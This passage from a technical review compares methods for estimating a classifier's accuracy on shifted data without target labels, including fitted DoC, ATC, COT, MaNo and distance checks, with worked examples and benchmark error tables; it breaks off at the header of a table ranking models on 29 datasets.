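Guillory and colleagues fitted a separate line for each of their twelve ImageNet networks. They divided the ImageNet-C corruptions into two groups, keeping similar corruptions together so that a line fitted on one group would be tested on unfamiliar corruptions in the other. The first group contains noise, weather effects and digital defects such as JPEG compression, and the second is mostly blurs. The natural shifts were three versions of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-Rendition, and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which consists of video frames from 30 classes.

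The table gives mean absolute errors in points, with the earlier figures for AC and unfitted DoC for comparison.

| Estimator | Noise and weather | Blurs | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 9.2 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
| Unfitted DoC | 5.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| DoC fitted on noise and weather | – | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |
| DoC fitted on blurs | 3.2 | – | 6.6 | 43.2 |
| DoC fitted on natural shifts | 7.0 | 9.6 | – | 29.2 |

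Guillory and colleagues got their lowest error on natural shifts, 5.0 points, by fitting the regression on noise and weather. They report a 46% reduction, measured against the main text's 9.2 points for AC. Part of that reduction came from DoC without any fitting, which had an error of 7.2 points. Fitting the regression on noise and weather lowered the error by another 2.2 points, while fitting it on blurs lowered it by only 0.6. Even the larger improvement is somewhat uncertain, because the reported intervals (5.0 ± 1.0 and 7.2 ± 1.6) overlap slightly.

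The bottom row is the most worrying because, on both groups of corruptions, a fit on natural shifts did worse than no fit at all. On blurs, it also did worse than plain AC.

A rough calculation explains nearly all of these numbers. If unfitted DoC predicts too small a loss on almost every shift, the average DoC equals the average gap minus the error of unfitted DoC. Dividing the gap by that DoC gives the slope that would be right for each kind of data:

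| Data | Average gap | Implied DoC | Gap ÷ DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and weather | 32.0 | 26.2 | 1.22 |
| Blurs | 32.8 | 28.5 | 1.15 |
| Natural shifts | 23.4 | 16.2 | 1.44 |
| ImageNet-A | 86.5 | 39.1 | 2.21 |

With a slope of 1.22, learned from noise and weather, the natural shifts' DoC of 16.2 gives a predicted accuracy loss of 19.8 points. This is 3.6 points too low, compared with a reported error of 5.0. With a slope of 1.44, learned from natural shifts, the predicted loss on blurs is 41.2 points, which is 8.4 too high, compared with a reported error of 9.6. For all nine combinations, the error calculated this way is within two points of the reported error. All but one of the calculated errors are slightly too low, as expected, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

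So the regression seems to do little more than learn a ratio on one kind of data and apply it to another. A ratio fitted on corruptions is too small for natural shifts but still closer to the right value than 1 is, so fitting helps but leaves the estimates somewhat optimistic. A ratio fitted on natural shifts is too large for corruptions and further from the right value than 1 is, which makes the estimates too pessimistic. Replacing the straight line with a neural network gave similar results, so the shape of the curve doesn't explain these errors.

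ImageNet-A's ratio is 2.21, far outside the range of the labelled shifts, and none of the fits came close to it. The best fit, on natural shifts, was still off by 29 points. Given how ImageNet-A's makers chose the images, no set of ordinary shifts is likely to have the right ratio.

### Why success on corruptions proves little

Guillory and colleagues also ran the regression with other measures of shift in place of DoC, including the Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and covariance of a network's internal features on source and target. When they fitted the regression on noise and weather and tested it on blurs, the Fréchet distance did as well as DoC, with an error of 3.8 points against 3.9. On natural shifts its error was 11.3 points, more than twice DoC's and higher than AC's.

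Another measure used a linear classifier trained to tell source features from target features, on the theory that a larger shift makes them easier to tell apart. Accuracy estimates based on this measure were off by 5.2 points on blurs and 33.5 on natural shifts, where assuming no loss of accuracy would have been off by 23.4. On ImageNet-A the average error was 111 points, which means some predicted accuracies fell outside the range from 0 to 100%, as linear regression allows.

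Yet across the natural shifts, this kind of measure had one of the strongest correlations with the accuracy gap, behind only the measures that use the network's output probabilities. The natural shifts follow a different line from the corruptions. A developer who had only corruptions to test on, or who looked only at correlations, could have confidently chosen this kind of measure.

DoC fitted on noise and weather gave worse estimates than AC on two of the eight corruptions in the blur group, defocus blur and Gaussian blur. Guillory and colleagues don't explain this. The lack of blurs in the fitting data can't be the whole reason, because the same fit improved the estimates on motion, glass and zoom blur.

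The method also worked poorly for networks trained on altered images. AugMix trains a network on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, and DeepAugment uses a second network to distort them. According to the paper's text, the fit made estimates worse only for the network trained with both, but according to a figure caption, it did so for AugMix-trained networks in general. Either way, the likely reason is that corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to such a network, so its performance on them is a poor guide to how it will handle new kinds of images. The network trained with both lost 20 points of accuracy on corruptions and 20 on natural shifts, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 37 and 25.

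The fit on noise and weather reduced AC's error by close to half on each of the six natural datasets, even sketches and renditions, which look nothing like corrupted photographs. But the error left on those two was larger than AC's uncorrected error on any of the four photographic datasets.

### New subtypes

Garg and colleagues object to fitting on labelled shifts at all. They argue that the relation between a measure such as DoC and accuracy varies with the kind of shift, and that making shifts with the right relation requires knowing in advance what the target will be like. Corrupting labelled data is an easy way to make shifts without new labels, but their objection is that the relation on those shifts may differ from the one on the target.

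The results of Su and colleagues indicate how wrong a slope fitted on one kind of shift could be on another. Their ResNet-50 lost about 28 points of accuracy on corruptions and the same on new subtypes, but the ratio of gap to DoC was about 1.6 for corruptions and 2.8 for new subtypes. Applying the corruption slope of 1.6 to new subtypes would predict a loss of 16 points instead of 28, which removes only a third of the error of unfitted DoC.

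Garg and colleagues ran such a test on LIVING-17, a BREEDS task with 17 broad categories of living things. They fitted a line to DoC on shifted images of familiar subtypes and applied it to shifted images of new ones. Instead of least squares, they used a method based on medians of slopes, which outliers barely affect. The equivalence of gap, residual and accuracy holds for that method too. The fit reduced the error from 24.4 to 13.3 points. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) was off by 10.2 points without a fitted line.

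They repeated the test on all four BREEDS tasks, with slightly different figures for LIVING-17. The errors are in points:

| Task | Unfitted DoC | Fitted DoC | Unfitted ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVING-17 | 24.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| NONLIVING-26 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| ENTITY-13 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| ENTITY-30 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

Fitting removed between 39% and 61% of the error, far more than subtracting the source residual did on any of these tasks. The paper concludes that ATC still outperforms fitted DoC, though fitted DoC was slightly better on NONLIVING-26 and the two were close on ENTITY-13.

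The test favours the fit in one respect, because it repeats nearly all the corruptions used in fitting. The familiar and the new subtypes each came in 99 versions, and 95 of those were the same corruptions at the same severities, so little besides the subtypes was new. On clean images of new subtypes, the improvement might be nearer the one-third that the results of Su and colleagues imply.

The test also favours ATC's reputation, because it compares unfitted ATC with a fitted estimator. A developer could regress accuracy on ATC's estimates too, a combination that Garg and colleagues don't report. Their result is a good reason to start from a better estimator, but it isn't evidence that fitting is useless.

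### Borrowing a correction from other datasets

The labelled shifts needn't come from the developers' own data. Rosenfeld and Garg tested whether a correction learned on ten image datasets would work on an eleventh. For each estimator, they chose a constant to subtract or a factor to multiply by so that the corrected estimates reached a target coverage on the ten datasets. They then applied the correction to the remaining dataset, and repeated the process with each dataset left out in turn. An earlier section gave the result of subtracting a constant from AC. The table shows the results for DoC, ATC and confidence optimal transport (COT) at target coverages of 90% and 99%.

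| Estimator and correction | MAE before | MAE at 90% | Coverage reached | MAE at 99% | Coverage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoC, constant | 10.5 | 15.8 | 87.8% | 46.7 | 95.6% |
| DoC, factor | 10.5 | 19.5 | 90.0% | 41.7 | 96.7% |
| ATC, constant | 6.7 | 11.7 | 90.0% | 30.9 | 97.8% |
| COT, constant | 6.9 | 11.5 | 87.8% | 23.2 | 95.6% |

Coverage came close to the 90% target but fell short of 99%, and the corrected estimates were much too low on average. For DoC, the formula for mean signed error from the section on measuring bias gives +9.8 points before the correction and −13.0 after it, so the constant must have been about 23 points. Subtracting it from every estimate removed the overestimate on most shifts, but on the 12% where the estimate was still too high, it was too high by 11.6 points on average, barely less than the 12.2 before the correction.

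The factor did worse than the constant at 90% coverage. If it multiplies the accuracy estimate, one explanation is that it lowers high estimates more than low ones, while the overestimates tend to be largest where accuracy is low. For example, a factor of 0.7 takes 27 points off an estimate of 0.90 but 15 points off an estimate of 0.50.

These figures don't measure how well a borrowed correction could do on average, because Rosenfeld and Garg chose the corrections for safety. Before correction, nearly all of DoC's error was overestimation, so subtracting about ten points instead of 23 might well have reduced the MAE. Nobody has tested whether the right constant is stable enough across datasets, but the persistent large overestimates suggest that it varies a lot.

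### Learning from many classifiers at once

Fitted DoC needs a new regression for every classifier. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with MetaEvaluator, a small neural network shared across classifiers. It predicts a model's accuracy from three distances between the model's features on its training data and on the target data, and from a context vector, a short list of numbers that represents the model.

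Training uses a pool of reference models with known accuracies on many datasets. It alternates between adjusting each model's context vector with the network fixed and adjusting the network with the vectors fixed. A new model needs only a new context vector, which can be learned in a few steps. The vector serves the same purpose as α and β in fitted DoC, and it avoids the problem of fitting several classifiers with one regression.

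To supply enough labelled shifts, Pham and colleagues used a diffusion model to edit benchmark photographs, changing features such as the lighting, background or weather. This produced about 2.5 million images. They also generated 3.4 million questions to translate into database queries. The total cost was under $1,000. On five image classifiers that weren't in the pool, MetaEvaluator's error averaged 3.8 points, against 16.6 for DoC and 17.5 for ATC. On database queries it averaged 3.7, against 15.9 for DoC and 17.7 for ATC. It also worked on models that return only text, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, with an average error of 4.7 points. In these tests DoC and ATC systematically overestimated accuracy, as in the earlier comparisons.

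That is a much bigger improvement than any fitted DoC achieved, but the conditions were favourable. MetaEvaluator also relies on fitting to labelled shifts, on a far larger scale, because a new model has to run on datasets with known answers before the method can assess it. Pham and colleagues call it label-free because the target has no labels. The edited images started from standard vision benchmarks, and the generated collection overlaps with every benchmark in the paper's coverage analysis. The targets may therefore have resembled the labelled shifts more than a new hospital's X-rays would.

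MetaEvaluator's inputs are surprising because feature distances failed in the ImageNet experiments. They even include a Fréchet distance, the measure that transferred so badly from corruptions to natural shifts. The variety of the labelled shifts may explain the difference. If so, much of the benefit comes from the training data, and DoC might also improve if it were fitted on the same collection. Two simple baselines also suggest that the data matter. They averaged the new model's known performance on the most similar labelled datasets, and their errors were about ten points, well below those of DoC and ATC. MetaEvaluator's further reduction to under four points must come from its method.

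### Predicting the gap without target data

Before they have any target data, developers might want to know how far accuracy will fall. Baweja (2026), in *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, tries to predict this for detectors that warn a satellite-navigation receiver of jamming or fake signals. The gap here is a fall in AUC instead of accuracy. A ridge regression predicts each detector's gap from statistics of its scores on source data, such as the AUC, the distance between the average scores for clean and disturbed signals, and how much the two sets of scores overlap.

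On simulated signals, the regression explained 47% of the variance in the gap for detectors left out of the fit, and 46% for types of interference left out of the fit. Part of this explained variance is arithmetic, because the gap is source AUC minus shifted AUC and source AUC is also a predictor. Without that predictor, the figures were 34% and 27%. Detectors with heavily overlapping scores tended to lose more AUC.

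The regression explained much less of the variance on real recordings. In data from Jammertest 2024, a national field test, it explained 11% for unseen detectors. For unseen types of attack, R² was −0.25, so guessing the average gap every time would have been more accurate. Baweja had preregistered the tests and reports the failure as a refutation of that part of the hypothesis.

A predictor like this also makes the same prediction for a given detector on every target, because it uses no target data. At best, it can predict the average loss over some expected range of conditions.

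Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, settle for ranking models. Their score comes from pairs of source images. For chest X-rays, it compares how much a model's outputs differ between two images of the same patient (SV, the average squared distance) with how much they differ between images of two different patients (AV):

STAMP = 1 − SV/AV.

If SV is 0.02 and AV is 0.10, the score is 0.8. A high score means the outputs depend mostly on the patient and little on how the image was taken, which should help the model at another hospital.

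Across 44 models with NIH X-rays as the source, the score, which uses no target data, had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.86 with the AUC on three external collections and 0.31 on a fourth that covers only pneumonia. The AUC on the source did about as well, with 0.86 to 0.89 on the first three and 0.29 on the fourth. Developers with labelled source data therefore gain little from the score if they only want to rank models. The score does contain some information that source accuracy doesn't, because on ImageNet models it still had a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.95 with accuracy on shifted data after Mahbub and Biswas controlled for source accuracy.

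STAMP doesn't estimate the accuracy or the gap, so it can't correct AC. The "residuals" that the paper mentions predicting are the amounts by which a model beats or misses the accuracy expected from its source performance, and they are unrelated to overconfidence.

### When training on labels makes things worse

The fits so far have had either few parameters or many labelled shifts. A more flexible model trained on labels from a single distribution can fail badly on the next one. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) shows this for language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The aim was to predict which questions a small model would get right, so that a system could send the others to a larger, more expensive one.

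The trained estimator was a logistic regression on an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It learned from 1,000 multiple-choice questions on which the small model's success was known. The untrained alternative was the average log-probability of the words in the model's own answer. The table gives the AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, averaged over three models:

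| Estimator | Same dataset | New dataset of trivia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 0.662 | 0.546 |
| Log-probability, untrained | 0.681 | 0.782 |

The trained estimator did barely better than chance on the new dataset. Nguyen argues that it had learned which topics were hard in the first dataset, and that this is of little use for trivia. The log-probability remained useful because it depends on how the model produced its answer.

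The experiment concerns the ranking of single answers rather than accuracy over a dataset. It also used a simplified version of the trained estimators that people deploy, and another language model judged most of the multiple-choice answers. But the learning curve is relevant to anyone who hopes to fix a poor fit with more labels. The trained estimator's performance levelled off after 250 to 500 examples, and more examples from the same dataset didn't consistently improve it, even on that dataset.

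## Estimators that replace the average of confidences

Unfitted and fitted DoC both correct average confidence (AC). Other estimators replace AC with a different summary of the model's outputs. Several of them have much lower errors than AC on the usual benchmarks, but they may still be biased.

### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, counts confident predictions instead of averaging confidences. It has two steps:

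1. On labelled source data, choose a threshold so that the share of inputs with a confidence above it equals the accuracy.
2. On the target, take the share of inputs above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy.

Here is an invented example with ten source inputs and ten target inputs:

| Source confidence | Correct? | Target confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 0.98 | yes |
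| 0.97 | yes | 0.93 | no |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.88 | yes |
| 0.92 | no | 0.82 | yes |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.74 | no |
| 0.85 | yes | 0.71 | yes |
| 0.80 | yes | 0.68 | no |
| 0.70 | no | 0.62 | no |
| 0.65 | yes | 0.58 | no |
| 0.55 | no | 0.51 | no |

Seven of the source predictions are correct, so seven source confidences must lie above the threshold. Any threshold between 0.70 and 0.80 works, such as 0.75. Four target confidences exceed 0.75, so ATC estimates the target accuracy correctly at 40%. AC estimates 74.5%, and unfitted DoC estimates 61.7%.

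Average confidence fell by only 8 points from source to target, while accuracy fell by 30. ATC's estimate fell by the full 30 because three more inputs dropped below the threshold, and each lowered the estimate by ten points. ATC isn't always more sensitive, though. If the four highest target confidences all fell to 0.76, average confidence would drop but ATC's estimate would stay at 40%.

ATC's estimate includes confident predictions that are wrong and leaves out unconfident ones that are right. Therefore

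estimate − accuracy = share confident but wrong − share unconfident but right.

On the source, mistakes above the threshold and correct answers below it are equally common by construction. The example has one of each, at 0.92 and 0.65. The target also happens to have one of each, at 0.93 and 0.71, so ATC's estimate of 40% is correct. If the prediction at 0.88 had been wrong too, accuracy would have been 30%, but ATC would still have given 40%. ATC is therefore unbiased on a target only if the shift adds equal numbers of mistakes above the threshold and correct answers below it.

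ATC depends only on the order of the confidences. If a model is overconfident on everything, the threshold ends up higher, so there is no source residual to subtract. With two classes, temperature scaling preserves the order, so it can't change ATC. With more classes, it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, and Garg and colleagues found that it usually helped. They also tried replacing the confidence with the negative entropy, Σ p_k log p_k, which uses the probabilities of all the classes and is highest when one class has nearly all the probability.

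### Where ATC is exact

Garg and colleagues analysed a simple two-class problem in which ATC estimates accuracy correctly. Each input has a reliable feature, whose sign always matches the class, and a spurious feature, equal to +1 or −1, which only sometimes matches the class. The shift changes how often the spurious feature matches. A linear classifier that gives both features positive weight loses accuracy when the spurious feature matches less often.

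Suppose the reliable feature is spread evenly between 1 and 9 for the positive class, and the classifier's score is this feature plus 3 if the spurious feature matches, or minus 3 if it doesn't. A positive score is correct for this class, and confidence grows with the absolute value of the score. The negative class is the mirror image.

- **Matching inputs:** scores run from 4 to 12, so every prediction is correct and confident.
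- **Mismatched inputs:** scores run from −2 to 6, so a quarter of the predictions are wrong.

If 10% of source inputs are mismatched, accuracy is 97.5%, so ATC needs a threshold that puts 2.5% of inputs below it. That threshold is an absolute score of 1, because the quarter of mismatched inputs with scores between −1 and 1 fall below it. Confident mistakes (scores from −2 to −1) are as common as low-confidence correct answers (0 to 1).

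If 60% of target inputs are mismatched, accuracy drops to 85%. A quarter of the mismatched inputs still fall below the threshold, so ATC also gives 85%. With the usual sigmoid confidence, AC would give about 90.5% and unfitted DoC about 89.8%. ATC is accurate here because the shift changes only the proportions of the two groups, and the threshold gives the right error rate within each.

That balance breaks if the inputs within a group change. Garg and colleagues show that ATC overestimates accuracy when the range of the reliable feature shrinks in the target. In this example ATC stays accurate if the range shrinks slightly, but suppose the feature now runs only from 1 to 3. All the mismatched inputs then have scores between −2 and 0, so the classifier gets every one of them wrong, yet half still lie above the threshold. No correct answers remain below the threshold to offset those mistakes.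 With 60% of inputs mismatched, accuracy is 40% and ATC gives 70%.

### ATC on the benchmarks

The table gives mean absolute errors, in points, from Garg and colleagues' main comparison. The networks are the same as in the earlier section on subtracting the source bias. The first column and the last two use temperature scaling.

| Target data | AC | ATC, unscaled | ATC, scaled | ATC with entropy |
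|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| FMoW | 12.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| RxRx1 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| ENTITY-13, familiar subtypes | 10.9 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| ENTITY-13, new subtypes | 21.6 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| ENTITY-30, new subtypes | 26.3 | 17.8 | 14.3 | 10.6 |
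| LIVING-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| NONLIVING-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 21.7 | 20.1 | 18.3 |

Even without scaling, ATC beat scaled AC in all 20 combinations of dataset and shift. On natural ImageNet shifts, the entropy version was off by less than a point. But on new subtypes, the errors were between 7 and 20 points even after scaling. Using entropy reduced the error on all four subtype tasks but nearly doubled it on ImageNet corruptions, so it isn't a safe default.

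Rosenfeld and Garg's comparison showed that ATC's remaining errors, like AC's, are mostly overestimates of accuracy. Lu and colleagues plotted estimated against true error on NONLIVING-26, and on some shifts ATC's estimate was near 10% when the true error was close to 100%. So ATC reduces the bias considerably but doesn't remove it, and its worst failures can be as bad as AC's.

A variant of ATC gives each predicted class its own temperature and threshold, much as Li and colleagues subtract a separate residual for each class. It lowered ATC's error on most of the tasks that Roschewitz and Glocker tested in a study described below. On iWildCam, where some animals are far more common than others, the error fell from 7.2 to 5.4 points. But on ImageNet-V2 it rose from 1.9 to 5.4 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images for each of its 1,000 classes, which is probably too few to set a separate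 threshold for each class.

### Confidence optimal transport

Confidence optimal transport (COT) adds information that AC ignores, namely how common each class was in the source data. Lu and colleagues define its estimate of the error rate as a Wasserstein distance,

estimated error = W(model outputs on the target, labels on the source).

COT assigns a label to every target input so that the labels have the same frequencies as in the source. Among all such assignments, it picks the one with the highest average model probability for the assigned labels, and that average is its accuracy estimate. As an earlier section showed, AC is the same calculation without the constraint on frequencies. Since adding a constraint cannot raise the highest average, COT's estimate is never higher than AC's.

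Suppose 10% of patients at the developers' hospital have pneumonia. At the new hospital, the classifier reports pneumonia in 40 of 100 X-rays, with a confidence of 0.9 on every image. The AC estimate of accuracy is therefore 90%. COT can label only ten images as pneumonia, so it has to switch 30 of the positive findings to healthy. Each switched image adds 0.9 to the expected number of errors, and each of the other 70 adds 0.1. The estimated error is (70 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.9) / 100 = 34%, and the estimated accuracy is 66%. If 10% of the new patients have pneumonia, at least 30 of the positive findings are wrong, so the true accuracy is at most 70%.

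But if the new hospital has an outbreak and 40% of its patients are ill, the classifier may be right 90% of the time, which would make COT 24 points too low. COT also does not correct for overconfidence that leaves the class frequencies unchanged. If the classifier reported pneumonia in exactly ten X-rays, COT would equal AC, however many of the ten were wrong.

Lu and colleagues also combined COT with ATC's idea. In COT with thresholding (COTT), one finds the cost threshold that matches the source error rate and then counts the target inputs whose cost exceeds it. These are some of their mean absolute errors in points:

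| Target data | AC | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 10.8 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| ENTITY-13, new subtypes | 29.6 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 5.5 |
| ENTITY-30, new subtypes | 27.6 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| NONLIVING-26, new subtypes | 31.4 | 19.9 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| CivilComments | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

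COT had a lower estimation error than AC in every row of the full comparison. Since COT can only lower AC's estimate, this is further evidence that AC's estimates run too high. COTT cut the estimation error on new subtypes by two thirds or more compared with AC, but these benchmarks suit it well because their class frequencies hardly change. CivilComments, where the model classifies online comments as toxic or not, has label shift, and COTT overestimated the error rate on it and did worse than AC.

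### Scores without a scale

The nuclear norm and MaNo give a score that should rise with accuracy, and turning that score into an accuracy estimate requires a regression on labelled shifts. They therefore have the same weakness as fitted DoC, since the fitted line may not hold on the target.

Both start from a table with one row per input and one column per class, filled with the model's probabilities. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies along independent directions. For N inputs and K classes (with N at least K), it can't exceed √(NK), so a natural score is

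(σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_K) / √(NK).

This score is high when the predictions are both confident and spread over all the classes. Xie and colleagues define MaNo's score as

(average of q⁴ over all N × K entries)^(1/4),

where q is an entry of the table. Raising the entries to the fourth power makes the large ones dominate, so the score mainly measures confidence. Xie and colleagues prove that it depends only on a type of average entropy. For 100 inputs and four classes, the scores are:

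| Model's outputs | AC | Nuclear norm | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, 25 inputs in each class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Certain, all inputs in one class | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Probability 0.25 for every class | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the nuclear norm is sensitive to predictions collapsing into one class. It can detect the same kind of failure as COT, and it can be wrong in the same way when one class really has become more common.

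MaNo also uses the truncated exponential described earlier, which replaces the softmax when the model seems too uncertain. Xie and colleagues judge this by averaging −log q over the table and comparing the result with a cut-off of 5. Lowering the cut-off to 3 reduced R² on PACS from 0.83 to 0.54, and raising it to 7 reduced R² on Office-Home from 0.93 to 0.78. Of the six values they report, only 5 worked well on both datasets, so the setting may not carry over to other data. They note that it may depend on the number of classes.

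They also converted each score into an accuracy by fitting a line on 90% of the shifted datasets in a benchmark and testing it on the other 10%. Usefully, they did this for AC, ATC and COT as well. The errors in points, averaged over three networks, were:

| Benchmark | AC | ATC | COT | Nuclear norm | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| ENTITY-13 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
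| ENTITY-30 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| LIVING-17 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| NONLIVING-26 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Office-Home | 1.8 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| DomainNet | 4.6 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 4.6 |

After the regression was fitted, ATC was worse than AC on five of the seven benchmarks. Much of ATC's usual advantage therefore seems to be that its estimates start closer to the identity line, and a regression can also move AC's estimates closer to that line. MaNo had the lowest error on the first five benchmarks.

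All of these errors are optimistically low, because the fitting and test datasets came from the same collection. On the BREEDS tasks, for example, both would include corruptions of the same images. Office-Home has only four visual styles, so its test share must have been very small. In a harder test, Xie and colleagues fitted the line on ImageNet-C and applied it to ImageNet-V2 images with ten new types of corruption. MaNo's points stayed close to the line, while AC's formed a separate trend. Both datasets in this test still consisted of corrupted photographs.

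### Disagreement between models

Another estimator, generalised disagreement equality (GDE), trains the same network twice with different random seeds and estimates accuracy as the share of target inputs on which the two copies agree. The idea is that the copies should give different answers on inputs that are hard for the network. Garg and colleagues cite a proof that agreement equals accuracy in expectation over training runs if the models are suitably calibrated on the target.

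For the first copy,

agreement − accuracy = share where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the first is right.

Suppose both copies are right on 60 of 100 X-rays, both are wrong on 20, and each is the only one right on another 10. With two classes, copies that are both wrong always give the same answer, so they agree on 80% of the X-rays while each is 70% accurate. Shared mistakes raise the estimate, and two copies trained on the same data are likely to share them, especially if both learned the same spurious feature.

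Garg and colleagues' results are consistent with that. On new BREEDS subtypes, GDE was off by 21 to 30 points, almost as much as scaled AC. On Amazon reviews it was off by 17.9 points, while AC was off by 2.4 and ATC by 1.6. Both Amazon models started from the same pretrained DistilBERT, which may have made their mistakes unusually similar. GDE also doubles the computation needed for training, and a hospital that has received only one finished model can't use it.

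### Checking the distance to the training data

Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, argue that an estimator shouldn't trust a model's output for an input unlike anything in the training data. They measure unfamiliarity with embeddings taken from the network's last layer before the logits. The procedure is:

1. For each source validation input, find its 25 nearest neighbours among the training embeddings and average the distances to them.
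2. Take the 99th percentile of these averages as the cut-off.
3. Count every target input whose average distance exceeds the cut-off as misclassified.
4. Apply ATC or GDE to the rest.

With ATC, an input now counts as correct only if it is both confident and close to the training data. The best version has a separate cut-off for each class. The table gives mean absolute errors in points:

| Target data | ATC | ATC with check | GDE | GDE with check | COT |
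|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 6.1 | 3.3 | – | – | 4.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 26.8 | 18.0 | – | – | 31.7 |
| LIVING-17 | 18.0 | 14.5 | 19.9 | 16.6 | 19.0 |
| NONLIVING-26 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 23.5 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| iWildCam | 7.2 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| PACS | 46.0 | 26.2 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 12.6 |

The check improved ATC on 14 of the 15 targets in the study, by a median of about 30%. It can only lower an estimate, so any improvement on a single dataset means ATC's estimate there was too high. The study reports only absolute errors, but these improvements, like COT's results, are indirect evidence of the errors' sign.

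On Camelyon17, the reason is visible in Roschewitz and Glocker's plot of one network's embeddings. One region has many images from the new hospital and few from the old ones, and nearly all the predictions there are wrong. The check helped less with new subtypes, reducing ATC's error by only 8% to 20% on the four BREEDS tasks. This suggests that many misclassified images of new subtypes lie close to the training data, which fits the earlier observation that the network responds to such images as if they were normal.

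Some distant inputs are classified correctly, although the check counts them all as wrong. Without any shift, it would reject about 1% of inputs, most of them probably classified correctly, making the estimate slightly too low. Under a severe shift, it could reject far more correct predictions. Roschewitz and Glocker acknowledge that this could make estimates much too low on data like PACS, where a network trained on photographs has to classify sketches and cartoons. They prefer that to an estimate that is too high, because a false alarm at least prompts someone to investigate. On iWildCam, the check made ATC worse, which they attribute to a validation set that lacked some of the animals and so gave a poor cut-off.

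### Learning where the model is right

Every method so far except the distance check works from the model's probabilities or predicted labels. *ALSA* (Anchors in Logit Space for Accuracy estimation; Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the logits instead. It learns from labelled source data which regions of logit space contain mostly correct predictions.

It places a set of anchors among the logit vectors. Anchor j has a position a_j, a height h_j, which is positive in regions where the model tends to be right and negative where it tends to be wrong, and a number v_j that controls how quickly its influence fades. The estimated chance that a prediction with logits z is correct is

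sigmoid( Σ_j h_j · exp(−v_j² · d(z, a_j)²) ),

where d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If z lies exactly on an anchor of height 2 and far from all the others, the chance is 0.88. With a height of −2 it is 0.12. An input far from every anchor would get 0.5, so Liu and colleagues replace that with 1/c for c classes, a random guess. This has a similar effect to a distance check. The accuracy estimate is the average of these chances over the target.

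The cosine ignores the length of the logit vector, so doubling every logit, which raised the confidence from 0.79 to 0.95 in an earlier example, doesn't change the formula's result. This might be an advantage, since growing logit length is one source of overconfidence. But Liu and colleagues argue for the method partly on the opposite ground, that the softmax discards information about the size of the logits.

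They tested the Gaussian form above and an exponential form, which uses d instead of d². The errors in points were:

| Target data | AC | ATC | COT | ALSA, Gaussian | ALSA, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 6.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 9.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
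| Amazon, first group | 3.7 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Amazon, second group | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

ALSA did very well on Amazon reviews, while ATC and COT did better on corruptions. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are both newly collected test sets for the same ten classes, yet the Gaussian form was clearly better on one and the exponential form on the other. A user without target labels could not tell which of the two forms to use.

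ALSA trains until its average estimate matches the source accuracy, so like ATC it has no source residual. But it still learns how outputs relate to correctness on the source, so misleading features can make it overestimate target accuracy, as they can with AC.

### Ranking models on 29 datasets

Yu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison with ODP-Bench. It measures rank correlation and so can't detect a constant bias, but an estimator that puts models in the wrong order can't be giving accurate values for models that differ much. They call a method effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeds 0.7. The second column counts those datasets from their results, and the rest give the correlations on three of the harder ones:

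| Method | Effective on (of 29) | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
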